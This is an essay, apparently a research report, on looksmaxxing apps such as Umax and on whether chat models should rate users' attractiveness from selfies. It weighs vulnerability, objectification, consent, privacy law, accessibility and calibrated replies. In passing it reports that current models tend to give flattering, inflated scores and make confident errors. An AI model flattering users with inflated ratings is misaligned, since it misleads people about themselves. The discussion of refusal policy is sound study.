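A whole industry of rating apps targets teenage boys. It grew out of looksmaxxing, which began more than a decade ago on forums for "incels", men who blame their lack of a partner on women's preferences for looks and money. The movement has since spread to TikTok and Instagram. Its advice ranges from skincare and exercise to growth hormones, surgery and "bone smashing", hitting the facial bones in the hope of reshaping them. There is no evidence that bone smashing works, and it can cause serious injury. *‘Looksmaxxing,’ focused on optimizing male physical appearance, raises concerns* (Feldscher, 2026), a Harvard account, reports that experts think the trend is growing.

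The best-known app is Umax, which launched in December 2023 and relied partly on OpenAI's technology. Sternlicht (2024) reports in *Inside the 'looksmaxxing' economy* that users uploaded photographs of their heads and received scores out of 100, including for masculinity, jawline and cheekbones, with tips for raising them. The subscription cost $3.99 a week, and the app scored users again each week. Its founder, Blake Anderson, said that by July 2024 it had more than 7 million downloads and about $500,000 in monthly revenue, and that 90% of users were males aged 16 to 45.

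Sternlicht couldn't verify the revenue, but if it is right, it equals only about 29,000 people paying every week of the month, or 0.4% of the downloads. Some will have paid for one week and left. Users had to pay to see their score, so the number of downloads probably overstates how many people ever saw one. Austria (2026), in *A Looksmaxxing App Promised I Could Be Hot in 90 Days*, tried Umax and two competitors and couldn't get a score from any of them without subscribing. None of the three apps meaningfully checked the user's age, and all of them used people with similar features, such as light eyes and fair skin, as examples of success.

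The Australian Psychological Society's *APS in the Sunday Telegraph* counts at least 26 such apps and describes another source of income. Some apps tell users what is wrong with their face, link to a product that can supposedly fix it, and get paid if users click or buy. One of them, Level Max, confirmed that it may earn a small commission. Together with weekly scoring, this gives the makers a reason to keep users slightly dissatisfied, since a user with a perfect score has nothing left to buy.

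The makers disagree. Anderson said he never wants users to feel so insecure that it affects their mental health, but that telling everyone to love themselves exactly as they are is "a dangerous mindset", because self-improvement has lifelong benefits. Level Max said that it discourages dangerous methods and encourages exercise, skincare and healthy habits. This defence justifies the advice much better than it justifies the scores. A boy with bad acne may benefit from being told to treat it, but that advice doesn't require scoring his cheekbones.

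Two young Australian reporters tried the apps for the same article. One, a 21-year-old, scored 89 out of 100 overall and felt pleased for about five seconds, until she saw that her "femininity score" was 58. Her colleague scored 87 but came away with new insecurities, because the app had also recommended changes to features that nobody can change. Both felt worse despite their high overall scores, though they are only two people, writing for a newspaper that had set out to criticise the apps.

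Psychologists in three countries have issued similar warnings:

- **Australia.** Erika Penney, president of the Australia Clinical Psychology Association, said that the apps make adolescents obsessed with their looks, and that mild advice can lead on to riskier methods. Kelly Gough, a director of the Australian Psychological Society, accused them of "monetising insecurity" and feared that users would move on to injections or surgery if their ratings didn't rise.
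- **United States.** In 2024 Tom Hildebrandt, who studies eating disorders at Mount Sinai in New York, described the effect of repeated negative feedback as "an erosion of the sense of self". Sarah Davis, another New York psychologist, had patients as young as 9 and saw a few practise "mewing", a tongue exercise meant to sharpen the jaw, during therapy. In 2026 the psychiatrist Gene Beresin reported a spike in adolescent boys whose preoccupation with their looks had damaged their health.
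- **Britain.** In 2026 Dawn Branley-Bell of Northumbria University warned that people may take a "4" from an AI as a scientific finding, when they would take the same remark from a person as an opinion. She also raised the possibility that an abusive partner could use a low score to belittle someone, though there is no direct evidence of this yet.

Clinicians see the people who are doing worst, so these warnings can't show what happens to a typical user. The apps' effects are also hard to separate from those of the videos and forums around them. Sternlicht quotes an influencer, Dillon Latham, who says that his insulting videos get far more views than his positive ones. If a boy watches the insulting videos every day, uses Umax and dislikes his face, the videos, the app or both could be the cause.

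### Users who were glad they asked

Republic World, however, reports that ChatGPT users have mostly appreciated its honesty, including when it mentions flaws. The Washington Post interviewed Kayla Drew, 32, who had asked ChatGPT about her skin, hair, clothes and make-up. When she asked about whitening her teeth, it told her to make sure her dental hygiene was good. According to Al-Sibai, Drew said, "Nobody else would come up to me and say that", and supposed she had needed to hear it.

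Drew spent roughly $200 on ChatGPT's suggestions, which is a lot for one round of shopping but slightly less than a year of Umax at $3.99 a week. At the time, OpenAI earned nothing from the product links in ChatGPT's answers, so it had less to gain financially from finding fault with her than an app company paid by commission would. Spending on surgery would be more worrying, particularly for someone with BDD, who is likely to be disappointed with the result and want another operation.

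Satisfied users are weak evidence too. They chose to ask, and people who were badly hurt may not want to discuss it with a reporter. Someone with BDD might also sincerely call a chatbot helpful just after it reassured them. But it would be condescending to assume they are all mistaken. Drew asked specific questions and got an answer she could act on, unlike someone who uploads the same selfie twenty times. What people would do instead also matters. Hemendinger describes online communities where boys post their picture and others "basically rip it apart", and almost any answer from ChatGPT would be kinder.

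### How many users are vulnerable, and could a model tell?

Estimates of how many people are vulnerable depend heavily on the measure used. In *Role of Attention Bias as a Moderator and Mediator*, 20.2% of 336 adolescents scored above the cut-off on a questionnaire about concerns over their looks. That isn't a diagnosis, and the share who score above a cut-off can be much larger than the share who have a disorder. *Muscle-building supplement use is associated with muscle dysmorphia symptomatology among Canadian adolescents* compares figures for muscle dysmorphia, a form of body dysmorphic disorder (BDD) in which people pursue muscularity obsessively. A questionnaire put 26% of a sample of Canadian boys and men above the cut-off, but only 2.2% of boys in an Australian national sample met clinical criteria. So perhaps one teenager in five worries enough to deserve some care, while one in fifty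 has a disorder.

Those figures are for people in general. The share is probably higher among people who ask an AI to rate their looks, and higher still among those who ask every day, because seeking reassurance is one of the symptoms. Nobody has published a figure for either group.

*Detecting body dysmorphic disorder in the age of algorithms* argues that AI could help cosmetic clinics recognise BDD from patterns in patients' language, behaviour and images. Ordinary dissatisfaction, such as worrying about one's skin before a wedding, tends to be temporary and proportionate. People with BDD fixate on a tiny or imagined flaw, are very distressed by it and may be unhappy with every procedure they have had. Practical Dermatology's *AI Beauty Tools May Favor Narrower Facial Aesthetic Standards* (2026) reports on a review that similarly advises surgeons to consider screening patients who bring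 in AI-edited pictures of how they want to look.

A chat model could look for some of the same signs. A user might keep returning to one feature, reject every reassuring answer, or call a nose deformed when it looks ordinary in the photograph. To recognize the last sign, the model must judge the nose correctly, and models have been poor at assessing individual features.

Even a good detector would wrongly flag many users, because most users don't have BDD. Suppose a model correctly flags 80% of users with BDD and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If 2.4% of 1,000 users have the disorder, the model would flag 19 of those 24 people, along with about 98 who don't have it. Only about one flagged user in six would have BDD. If 10% of the people who ask for scores had it, nearly half of the flags would be right. Neither result would justify telling someone they have a psychiatric disorder, but a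 false alarm does much less harm if the model only becomes more careful about what it says.

Researchers could measure the real error rates with scripted conversations. Sheen, Mullarkey and colleagues (2025), in *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas*, tested how chatbots answer questions about eating, weight and appearance from ten invented teenagers. A similar test could give some personas BDD and others ordinary worries, then check whether the model treats the two groups differently.

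All of these signs take time to appear, though. Many people with BDD hide their symptoms out of shame, and a chatbot that doesn't keep earlier conversations has no record of someone asking the same question yesterday. If the first message is a selfie and the words "rate me out of 10", it could come from a person with BDD or from someone choosing a profile picture, and the message would look the same.

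## Should a model refuse?

A model that receives a selfie and the words "rate me out of 10" must respond without knowing who is asking. It could refuse, which here means giving no score or ranking, though it might still describe the photograph or suggest a haircut. People support and oppose refusal for very different reasons, some of which apply only to certain users or kinds of answer.

### A number sounds like a measurement

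A score estimates some group's opinion, but the user sees a number from a machine and can't easily check it. People may therefore give it more weight than the same remark from a friend, as the psychologist Dawn Branley-Bell worried they would with a "4" from an AI.

Stark and Hutson (2022), in *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence*, go much further and call for the abolition of physiognomic AI, which they name after the discredited practice of reading character from faces. This is software that uses people's physical features or behaviour to infer or rank their body composition, perceived character, capabilities, future social outcomes or legally protected traits such as race. They call the desire to assign a number to every element of the human body "fundamentally fraught".

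Attractiveness isn't on their list. They mainly argue that nobody can reliably judge character or capabilities from external features. That argument doesn't apply to attractiveness, which people judge from those features, but it does apply to remarks that may accompany a score, such as a prediction that a man will never find a partner.

The argument that a score is misleading is decisive against a bare number, but less certain against a labelled one. A label such as "Australian students would probably give this photo about 4 out of 7" makes clear that the score is an estimate of opinion, not a fact about the face. But people can easily skip a label, and no published study appears to have tested whether those who read one treat the score as an opinion.

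### Nobody can see who is asking

Suppose a score would badly hurt a few users and slightly please the rest. If a model can't tell the two groups apart, it has to treat them alike, and a small pleasure for many may not justify serious harm to a few.

In *Bodily Appearance, Respect for Persons, and Protecting the Vulnerable* (2025), the political philosopher Andrew Mason writes that we can hardly judge how a comment on someone's looks will affect them unless we know them very well. Even a compliment can go wrong, because someone who hears that their new hairstyle looks great may wonder what was wrong with the old one. A chatbot often knows much less about a user than a friend would.

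How far this argument goes depends on the numbers. Let *p* be the share of vulnerable users, *H* the harm that a score does to each of them, and *B* the benefit to each of the others. Refusing everyone is better than answering everyone if

*pH > (1 − p)B*

If 2.4% of the people who ask have BDD, the rate among American adults, *H* must be more than about 41 times *B*. If 10% have it, *H* must be more than 9 times *B*. Nobody has measured *H* or *B*. A ratio of 41 seems quite possible if the benefit is briefly satisfied curiosity and the harm is a week of compulsive checking. It is less likely if the benefit is help choosing between two photographs for a dating profile. *H* includes only harm that a refusal would prevent, so it is smaller if the person would then get the same score from an app.

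Mason accepts that adults may sometimes comment on each other's looks, since people enjoy beauty and talking about looks is part of many friendships. For adults he defends a weaker duty to treat everyone's appearance as good enough, in the sense that no one is obliged to change it. He suggests a stricter norm for children and adolescents, that they not comment on each other's appearance except to celebrate what is unusual, surprising or interesting about it. This exception comes from the philosopher Sherri Irvin, who recommends exploring what is distinctive about a body without judging it. Mason's reasons for the stricter norm are that children are more easily hurt and that a simple rule is easy to explain.

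The risk to vulnerable users is a better reason to refuse to give attractiveness scores, which most users can do without, than to refuse all discussion of appearance. If having some vulnerable users were enough to justify refusing a whole subject, models would also have to refuse to count calories, because some of the people who ask have anorexia, and few people would accept that.

### One taste for millions

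The philosopher Heather Widdows argued in her book *Perfect Me* (2018) that beauty has become an ethical ideal, so people who fall short of it feel they have failed as people. She holds that we don't choose this ideal individually but have it imposed on us collectively, according to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. She also thinks the range of bodies our culture considers beautiful has narrowed, according to Guernica. Widdows (2026) later listed the ideal's four features in *Lookism* as thinness, firmness, smoothness and youth, and says that cultures everywhere now require some combination of them.

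AI models could further narrow the range of looks considered attractive. Friends asked which photograph looks best would answer from their own different tastes, but a million people who ask the same model get roughly one taste. Asking a second chatbot doesn't help much, since GPT, Claude and Gemini give similar scores. Widdows uses "attractive" to mean close to the ideal, as distinct from desirable to a particular person. A model that scores only how closely people fit the ideal leaves out the individual tastes that make other people desirable too.

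The argument also needs a reason to hold a company responsible for an effect that no single reply causes. Mason (2021) provides one in *What's wrong with everyday lookism?*, arguing that comments on people's looks can be wrong because of their cumulative consequences. Someone who makes an unkind remark can say that they control only their own remarks, but a company controls all the comments its model makes on millions of faces.

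On the other hand, Widdows described the converging ideal years before people could ask ChatGPT about a selfie, so it was already spreading without chatbots, and nobody has measured how much chatbots add. She also doubts that ignoring the subject helps. She writes that appearance has become more important over recent decades, even though people have largely ignored discrimination based on it.

If chatbots narrow beauty standards, they will probably do it mainly by steering thousands of people towards the same eyebrows and jawline, since a score alone doesn't change anyone's face. A model that refused to score anyone but gave everyone the same cosmetic advice could do more damage than one that only gave scores.

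### Grading a person like an object

Some people would object to scoring even if it were accurate and harmless, because they find it degrading to rate a person out of 10. Philosophers call this objectification. Martha Nussbaum's *Objectification* (1995) distinguishes seven ways of treating a person as a thing, such as treating them as interchangeable with others or as someone whose feelings don't count. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Objectification*, Rae Langton later added three more, including "reduction to appearance", which means treating someone primarily in terms of how they look. Scoring seems to objectify people, because it ignores everything about them except their looks and treats those with the same score as interchangeable.

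Nussbaum's analysis limits the objection, because she argues that some of these kinds of treatment can be good or bad depending on the context. She gives the example of using a lover's stomach as a pillow, which is harmless if he agrees and his partner generally treats him as more than a pillow. Someone who uploads their own photograph has likewise agreed to a judgement of their looks, and that judgement needn't affect how the model treats them in the rest of the conversation.

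Mason reaches a similar conclusion by comparing looks to skills. Judging one person's skills more valuable than another's doesn't usually treat the less skilled person as morally inferior, and he thinks the same is true of looks. Floris's *On Being Aesthetic Unequals* explains when such judgements become unjust. It distinguishes esteem, which people get for particular qualities, from respect, which everyone is owed equally. Ranking pianists by talent is fine in itself, but it becomes unjust if the judges mark Black pianists down because they respect Black people less. A ranking can also be unjust because of its effects, as when a society considers fat people ugly and then bullies and excludes them.

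A beauty score can fail this test by being based on unequal respect or by leading to it. To the extent that raters marked darker skin down out of prejudice, a model that learned from them produces a ranking based on unequal respect. Whether a score leads to unequal respect depends on how people use it. Mason borrows some criteria for judging this from the philosopher Carina Fourie, including whether people express their low opinion in a humiliating way and whether the ranking affects many areas of life. The live contests in which viewers mock the loser are clearly humiliating. A score that an adult reads in private and then forgets lowers their standing much less.

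The philosopher Clare Chambers makes a narrower objection. She argues that when we say some people's bodies must change to meet others' standards, we treat those people as inferior. Mason replies that someone who urges a friend with a facial disfigurement to have surgery so that strangers will stop staring may be mistaken, but isn't being disrespectful. He accepts, though, that in a society that values looks as highly as ours, treating someone's appearance as unacceptable is normally disrespectful. The objection is therefore stronger against a model that tells someone they need a new nose than against one that rates them 6 out of 10.

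### The person who didn't agree

If the photograph shows somebody else, the user's consent doesn't cover them. The person pictured may not want software to grade them, can't dispute the score, and will suffer the consequences if it spreads around their school.

People comment on strangers' looks without permission, and nobody expects a fan to ask an actor before calling him handsome. Such remarks are usually soon forgotten, whereas a user can save a score and compare it with other people's. It also matters morally whether the person being judged asked for the opinion, and when a user requests a score, the person in the picture hasn't. The philosopher Kate Manne, whom Mason quotes, reserves the right to think badly of people for a rude opinion of her body, "and doubly so for expressing it when nobody asked you".

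Stark and Hutson think even consent isn't enough, because notice, consent and human review only make this kind of software seem legitimate. Their argument is convincing for a job applicant who could lose a chance at the job by saying no, but much less so for an adult who scores a selfie out of curiosity and loses nothing by closing the app.

Biometric privacy law is mostly about identifying people, so it may not protect the person pictured. The best-known American example, Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, requires a private company to inform people and get their written release before collecting a "biometric identifier". The term covers a scan of face geometry but not a photograph. Stark and Hutson note that the Act lets individuals sue and bans companies from profiting from people's biometrics. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional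 or reckless one.

Courts have allowed claims over face scans made from ordinary photographs, so the exclusion of photographs doesn't protect every company that analyses them. But in 2024 a federal appeals court ruled in a case against Meta that the Act doesn't cover a numerical "face signature" that can't identify anyone. A chat model that converts a picture into numbers only to produce a score may therefore fall outside the Act. An app that measures someone's jaw and stores the measurements under their name probably runs a greater legal risk. Stark and Hutson want legislators to add physiognomic AI to the practices that such laws prohibit.

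The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes a similar distinction. Article 9 restricts the use of biometric data to identify someone uniquely. Recital 51 explains that a photograph counts as biometric data only when someone processes it by technical means that allow unique identification or authentication. Scoring a face doesn't require such processing.

The GDPR's ordinary rules still apply, because a picture of an identifiable person and a score attached to that person are both personal data. The company that provides the model needs a legal basis for using the picture, such as consent or a legitimate interest, and the person can ask for a copy of the data the company holds about them. Someone who scores a friend for fun is probably exempt, since the regulation excludes purely personal or household activity, but that exemption doesn't cover the company.

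Neither law clearly prohibits a chatbot from scoring a stranger's photograph. The moral objection is stronger than the legal one because the stranger takes all the risk and gets no benefit.

### Adults asking about themselves

When an adult asks about their own photograph, the answer affects almost no one else. Adults may ask a surgeon or a blunt friend for an opinion, and it can be insulting for a model to refuse them because some other user might be hurt. Manne's view that a person's body is for them and no one else supports this argument, because it leaves each person free to decide how to regard their own looks.

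Widdows disputes how free the decision is. According to a University of Birmingham (2019) briefing on her book, nobody forces us to pursue the beauty ideal, but we can't simply opt out. This may explain why many people ask for a score. But refusing to give one doesn't reduce the pressure on them, and gyms and hairdressers serve people who come because of the same pressure.

The choice also has to be informed. Caitlin Curtis, quoted in the University of Queensland's *Me, myself and AI* (2025), points out that ChatGPT has no medical training and no information about the user's health. These gaps matter a great deal when a user asks for advice about Botox, though they matter little for a score.

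A better reply to the argument from autonomy is that it shows only that a model may answer an adult, not that it should. The right to ask a question doesn't include a right to an answer. A friend can decline to rate someone's face without disrespecting their autonomy, and so can a company's model.

### Models already judge art, writing and clothes

Chat models will mark a poem out of 10 or advise someone against a jacket. People disagree about poems, as they do about attractiveness, and a low mark can hurt a vulnerable poet. If disagreement and possible hurt were sufficient reasons to refuse, models should also refuse to mark poems or give advice on clothes. Hardly anyone wants that, so critics of attractiveness scores need to explain what makes faces different.

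People can rewrite a poem or change a jacket after a low score, but they can do little about the distance between their eyes. A reputation for bad poetry also rarely affects the rest of someone's life, while Widdows cites evidence that looks influence pay, teachers' expectations and criminal sentences. And people who don't care for poetry can ignore it, which is much harder to do with beauty.

These differences justify more caution about faces, but not about everything in a photograph. Users can change their clothes, hair and lighting, or choose another picture, so a model that advises on jackets has little reason to refuse questions about those things. Taste in jackets is also subjective, so such a model shouldn't refuse to rate attractiveness just because beauty is subjective.

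### Is refusing dishonest?

A model that can estimate how strangers would rate a photograph misleads the user if it replies that everyone is beautiful in their own way, because that implies there is nothing to estimate. Big Think, introducing an interview with Widdows, makes the same complaint about parents, writing that if we tell our children that looks don't matter, "we're lying to them".

Honesty is a good reason for a model not to evade a request for a score, but the model can still refuse openly. It can honestly say "I don't score people's looks," but not "I can't judge attractiveness from a photo" if it ranks faces better than a typical volunteer. Answering can also mislead, since chat models tend to overrate faces. An honest model has to give its real reason for declining, and any score it does give should be as accurate as it can make it.

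### Where refused users go

If ChatGPT refuses to rate a selfie, the user can open Umax instead, or post the selfie on a forum where strangers will criticize it harshly. Refusing could make things worse overall if those alternatives do more harm than ChatGPT would have done.

Whether refusing does more harm than giving a score depends on how many refused users turn to a rating app instead. Suppose a chatbot's score does one unit of harm and an app's score does three. Refusing then does more harm if more than a third of refused users turn to the app. Nobody has published the real share. People who asked on impulse may give up, while people determined to hear the worst may use the app whatever the chatbot tells them.

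A company shouldn't rely on this argument alone, because anyone who sells something harmful can point to a competitor who sells something worse. But it is a reason not to refuse without offering other help. A user who is told only "I can't help with that" still has their question and a reason to ask it elsewhere. Help choosing a photograph may remove that reason.

### People who think too little of their looks

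An honest estimate could help some people. Someone who has believed since school that they are ugly might be relieved to learn that strangers find them average, and might trust that estimate more from a machine than from a relative.

For this to work, the person must underrate themselves, the estimate must be accurate and the person must believe it. But people tend to overrate their own looks, so accurate scores would probably disappoint more people than they cheered up. With current models, a user's relief might also be based on an inflated score. People with BDD have the most to gain from a better opinion of their looks, but a reassuring score is unlikely to give them a lasting one.

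Correcting a mistake about the photograph is often safer. For example, a selfie taken at arm's length makes the nose look larger than it does from across a table, and a model can explain this without judging the nose.

### Blind and low-vision users

Most of these arguments assume that users can see themselves in a mirror. Before OpenAI released GPT-4V in 2023, it worked with Be My Eyes, which builds tools for people who are blind or have low vision. The trial of the resulting tool, Be My AI, began with nearly 200 people and had grown to 16,000 by September, with users requesting an average of 25,000 descriptions a day.

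The testers repeatedly asked for descriptions of faces, including their own and those of people they met or saw in social media posts. OpenAI acknowledged that a sighted person can get this information by standing in a public place or looking in a mirror. One tester was grateful for descriptions of family members, including some who had died. OpenAI said it was designing safeguards that would let the product describe faces without identifying people by name.

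Users of Be My AI told the American Foundation for the Blind they found it useful for describing photographs and clothing and for reading menus and food labels. One called it "another layer of dignity" because it gave blind people more anonymity in tasks that normally require sighted help. In April 2026, Vision Australia described new "AI mirror" apps that give blind people feedback and advice on their make-up, outfit, hair and face shape. It said the apps could also have negative effects, which researchers are now studying.

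People who can't see their own appearance may still care about it a great deal. *More than One Step at a Time* (2025), a study of make-up routines, describes make-up as a way for many blind and low-vision people to reclaim agency, autonomy and identity. Floris, writing about homelessness, argues that a society of equals must give everyone reasonable control over how they present themselves to others, and his conclusion applies here too.

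Stark and Hutson reject the use of physiognomic AI for accessibility and compare its supporters to phrenologists, who also believed they were doing good. Their objection is reasonable for software that claims to read a stranger's character, but it is a poor reason to stop a model from telling someone their lipstick is smudged, because that involves no judgement of character, ability or prospects.

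A description without a score meets most of these needs. In the research behind *BlindSpot*, a prototype mirror that uses GPT-4, blind people wanted to check for food around their mouth, the quality of their make-up and the cleanliness of their face. Users can upload a photograph of how they normally look, then the one they want to check. This lets the model compare them with their usual appearance rather than with other people.

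But a mirror also gives sighted people an overall impression, and a blind user may want one too. Someone who asks "Do I look good in this?" needs more than a list of facial features. A model can answer in words, as a friend would. A number would add little, since mirrors don't give sighted people one either.

A score is also riskier for a blind user, who can't check it against the photograph and has to ask someone else. The Be My Eyes testers complained about confident errors, such as when the model told one of them about a menu item that didn't exist. Be My Eyes users can switch from the AI to a human volunteer, who could also give a second opinion on the user's appearance.

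### Four cases

The same arguments lead to different answers depending on who is in the photograph and who wants the judgement.

| Photograph | Best reason to answer | Best reason to refuse | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adult's own | They asked about themselves | They may be vulnerable | A model may give a careful estimate but needn't |
| A teenager's own | They may turn to a harsher app | They are more easily hurt | No score, but help with things they can change |
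| A stranger's | A blind user may need a description | The stranger hasn't agreed | Describe, but don't score |
| Job applicants' | Looks matter in a few jobs | Looks are irrelevant to most jobs | Don't rank by looks |

**An adult's own photo.** This is the only one of the four cases in which the person asking for the judgement is also an adult who can accept the risk. A company could reasonably choose to allow or refuse the request. The case for refusing becomes stronger if the user keeps returning to the same flaw, because there is more evidence that they are vulnerable and each new score tells them less.

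Autonomy counts for less when a teenager asks a model to rate their own photo, and Mason's argument for a simple, strict rule applies to models as well as to classmates. The best argument for answering is that rating apps already target teenage boys, but that is a reason to give them better help rather than a gentler score. When a model can't tell whether a user is 17 or 19, a 19-year-old loses little if it withholds the score.

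When a blind user asks what someone at a party looks like, a description gives them information that everyone else in the room already has, without grading anyone. Calling a film star handsome does little harm because actors expect the public to comment on their looks, but a classmate or colleague hasn't accepted that kind of attention. If four friends all agree to be ranked, consent is no longer an objection, but one of them will still come last in front of the others.

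**Job applicants.** Mason (2023) argues in *What's Wrong with Lookism?* that appearance discrimination can be wrong because it is disrespectful, gives weight to irrelevant features, or contributes to unjust effects. Ranking applicants for an accounting job by their looks clearly gives weight to an irrelevant feature. It also adds to a disadvantage that unattractive people already face elsewhere.

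Mason and Minerva (2020) argue that Britain's Equality Act, which already covers race, sex and seven other characteristics, should protect appearance too. Widdows notes that unattractive people don't form a clearly defined group, and that to use the law they would have to say in public that someone had treated them badly because of their looks. These are problems for courts, and they don't prevent a model from declining to rank the applicants.

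There are exceptions for jobs in which appearance is part of the work. Mason, quoted by Floris, uses the term "reaction qualifications" for qualities that count because of how people respond to whoever does the job. An employer can't justifiably extend this to every shop assistant just because customers respond to looks, since some customers also respond to race, and that doesn't make being white a qualification. A casting director looking for someone to play a 70-year-old can ask an AI model which actors look old enough without asking which is the most attractive.

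## If a model answers, what should it say?

A company that lets its model judge an adult's own photograph still has to decide what the reply should contain. Here are five possible replies to the request "Rate my face out of 10".

| Reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Flat refusal | "I don't rate people's looks." |
| Flattering number | "Easily an 8! You have a lovely smile." |
| Bare number | "7." |
| Calibrated estimate | "Strangers would probably put this photo somewhat above the middle of a set of plain portraits, though they could put it slightly below. One particular person might think almost anything." |
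| Help without a number | "I don't score faces, but I can help with what the photo is for. If it's for a profile, turn towards the window, because your eyes are in shadow. Is it for a profile, or is something about your looks bothering you?" |

A flat refusal is easy to apply consistently, and it gives someone with body dysmorphic disorder (BDD) no score to dispute. But it doesn't address the user's reason for asking, and it can sound like a reprimand. In pilot tests by Grandas and colleagues, a typical refusal included the claim that rating faces "can be harmful", which an adult choosing a profile picture may find absurd.

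A flattering number pleases most people. Lillian Reuman, writing for Massachusetts General Hospital's programme on obsessive-compulsive disorder, considers compliments healthy in most situations but warns that someone with body dysmorphic disorder may take one as a joke or be upset by it. A model that gives nearly everyone an 8 also gives them no information.

A bare number is what the user asked for, but it has no label or range, and from current models it will probably be flattering.

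The calibrated estimate describes what the model can predict. It takes longer to read and may disappoint the user. A person with body dysmorphic disorder can also worry about "somewhat above the middle" as easily as about a 7.

Someone who wants a better profile picture will get more from advice about lighting than from any score. But some adults want to know how they look, and advice without a score leaves that question unanswered.

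Some evidence suggests that people prefer this kind of partial help to a flat refusal. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people judged 3,840 pairs of requests and replies. Replies that gave general information but left out potentially harmful details cut negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. The study measured people's opinions of the replies, not whether the replies helped them, and it covered potentially harmful requests in general, not selfies. The nine models the researchers examined rarely replied this way on their own. Reward models, which score possible replies during training, also undervalued partial help, so a developer who wants it may have to train for it.

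### Turning a 5 into a range

To give a calibrated estimate, a developer has to convert the model's score into a prediction of what people would think. Suppose GPT-5.3 gives a face 5 on the 1-to-7 scale that Grandas and colleagues used. Its scores for their 102 faces averaged 4.41, with a standard deviation of 0.66, so this face's distance from the average, in standard deviations, is

*(5 − 4.41) / 0.66 = 0.89*

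GPT's scores had a correlation of about .75 with the volunteers' average scores. The best prediction of the volunteers' opinion is therefore three quarters as far from the average:

*0.75 × 0.89 = 0.67*

On a normal curve, 0.67 standard deviations above the average is the 75th percentile, so the best guess is that the volunteers, on average, would rate this face above about three quarters of the others.

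That guess has an error with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.75²), or 0.66. (It matches the spread of GPT's scores only by coincidence.) In a normal distribution, 80% of cases fall within 1.28 standard deviations of the average, so the 80% range is

*0.67 ± 1.28 × 0.66 = −0.18 to 1.52*

These limits are the 43rd and 94th percentiles. The same steps give the other rows of this table:

| Opinion to predict | Correlation | Best guess (percentile) | 80% range |
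|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers' average, from several GPT calls | .75 | 75th | 43rd to 94th |
| Volunteers' average, from one GPT call | about .68 | 73rd | 37th to 94th |
| One volunteer's opinion | about .45 | 66th | 23rd to 94th |

For one volunteer, the percentile is where the face falls in that volunteer's ranking. A weaker correlation widens the range but also moves its centre closer to the average, so the top of the range barely changes.

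The user asked for a score out of 10, though, so the model has to convert the percentile. The volunteers' average scores for the faces had a mean of 3.02 and a standard deviation of about 0.8, so the predicted score is 3.02 + 0.67 × 0.8, or about 3.6 out of 7. That is 4.8 on a 1-to-10 scale, where GPT's own 5 out of 7 becomes a 7. "Above three quarters of these faces" and "4.8 out of 10" describe the same estimate, but most people would much rather hear the percentile. The percentile is also less misleading because it doesn't depend on how strictly the volunteers used the scale, though the model has to state which faces it is comparing the user with.

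The calculation makes three assumptions:

- **Normal distributions.** Grandas and colleagues' tests rejected this for every volunteer and for three of the four models, so the percentiles are approximate.
- **Rank correlations used as ordinary ones.** This probably matters little, because the researchers found that the two kinds were very similar in their data.
- **A photograph like those in the set.** The faces had neutral expressions and the same studio lighting, which hardly describes a selfie.

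The assumption about the photograph is the least safe. If the correlation with the average opinion were only .50 for selfies, the best guess would fall to the 67th percentile and the range would start at the 25th. The model's average rating might also be different for selfies. If GPT typically gave smiling selfies a 5, a 5 would put someone at the 50th percentile, not the 75th.

A model can't work any of this out from one face. The developer has to collect human ratings of ordinary selfies, do the conversion, and repeat it for each new version of the model. A chatbot that writes "between the 43rd and 94th percentile" without such data has made up the range as well as the score.

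### Do people notice the caveat?

An accurate range helps only if people take it in. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) warns that readers often ignore a confidence interval and remember only the key number. It suggests leaving out the average so that readers have to look at the spread. This is advice rather than an experimental result, but experiments have tested similar questions.

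Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, studied how people use a number that an AI gives them about a picture. About 400 Americans guessed how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a photographed jar, saw an estimate from GPT-4o, and guessed again. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the estimate:

*weight of advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)*

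Someone who guesses 300, sees an estimate of 500 and changes their guess to 400 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Some participants also saw a reminder to verify the information, which lowered the average weight but didn't make them significantly better at telling helpful estimates from unhelpful ones. Across all versions of the task, when people's first guess clearly differed from the AI's number, they moved towards it in about 80% of trials and adopted it almost completely in about a third.

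Another version left out the final number and gave only the reasoning behind it. People then relied on the AI less and were better at keeping their own guess when the AI's was no better, though they took longer. This modestly supports describing an estimate in words. The effect could differ for someone asking about their own face, who cares much more about the answer than someone guessing the number of jellybeans.

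A disclaimer may even increase trust. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) showed 52 people short texts on finance, health and AI, with disclaimers in different positions or none. Some participants took a warning that the AI text might be inaccurate as a sign of honesty. The position of the disclaimer made no significant difference, but the measure was poor, because people rated the disclaimer's influence on them at an average of 3.12 out of 5 even for texts that had no disclaimer, compared with 3.40 for texts with one in bold.

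*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. Citing sources reduced reliance on wrong answers. Justifying an attractiveness score by mentioning "balanced proportions" may therefore make the score more convincing without making it more accurate, especially since models have been poor at measuring faces. A model would do better to state whose ratings its estimate comes from.

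People don't always believe a confident AI, however. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), as an AI's stated confidence that someone was deceptive rose, participants' judgments moved further from its verdict. In the low-accuracy condition, the average gap grew from about 6 points when the AI was indecisive to about 40 when it was very confident. Some of that growth is inevitable, since an extreme verdict leaves more room to disagree. But the result is still a reason to doubt that users will accept a harsh score just because a model states it confidently.

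The evidence closest to body image comes from labels on pictures of thin models, such as a note that the image was altered. *A systematic review on the effects of media disclaimers* covers 15 experiments with women. YFile, York University's news site, reports that the labels had no benefit in 11 of them, helped in three and did harm in one. Warning labels made women who were already unhappy with their bodies more dissatisfied. A researcher writing in The Conversation explains that the ideal image still sets the standard even when women know it is fake. By the same reasoning, someone told "4 out of 10, but this is only an estimate" could still be affected by the score despite the caveat.

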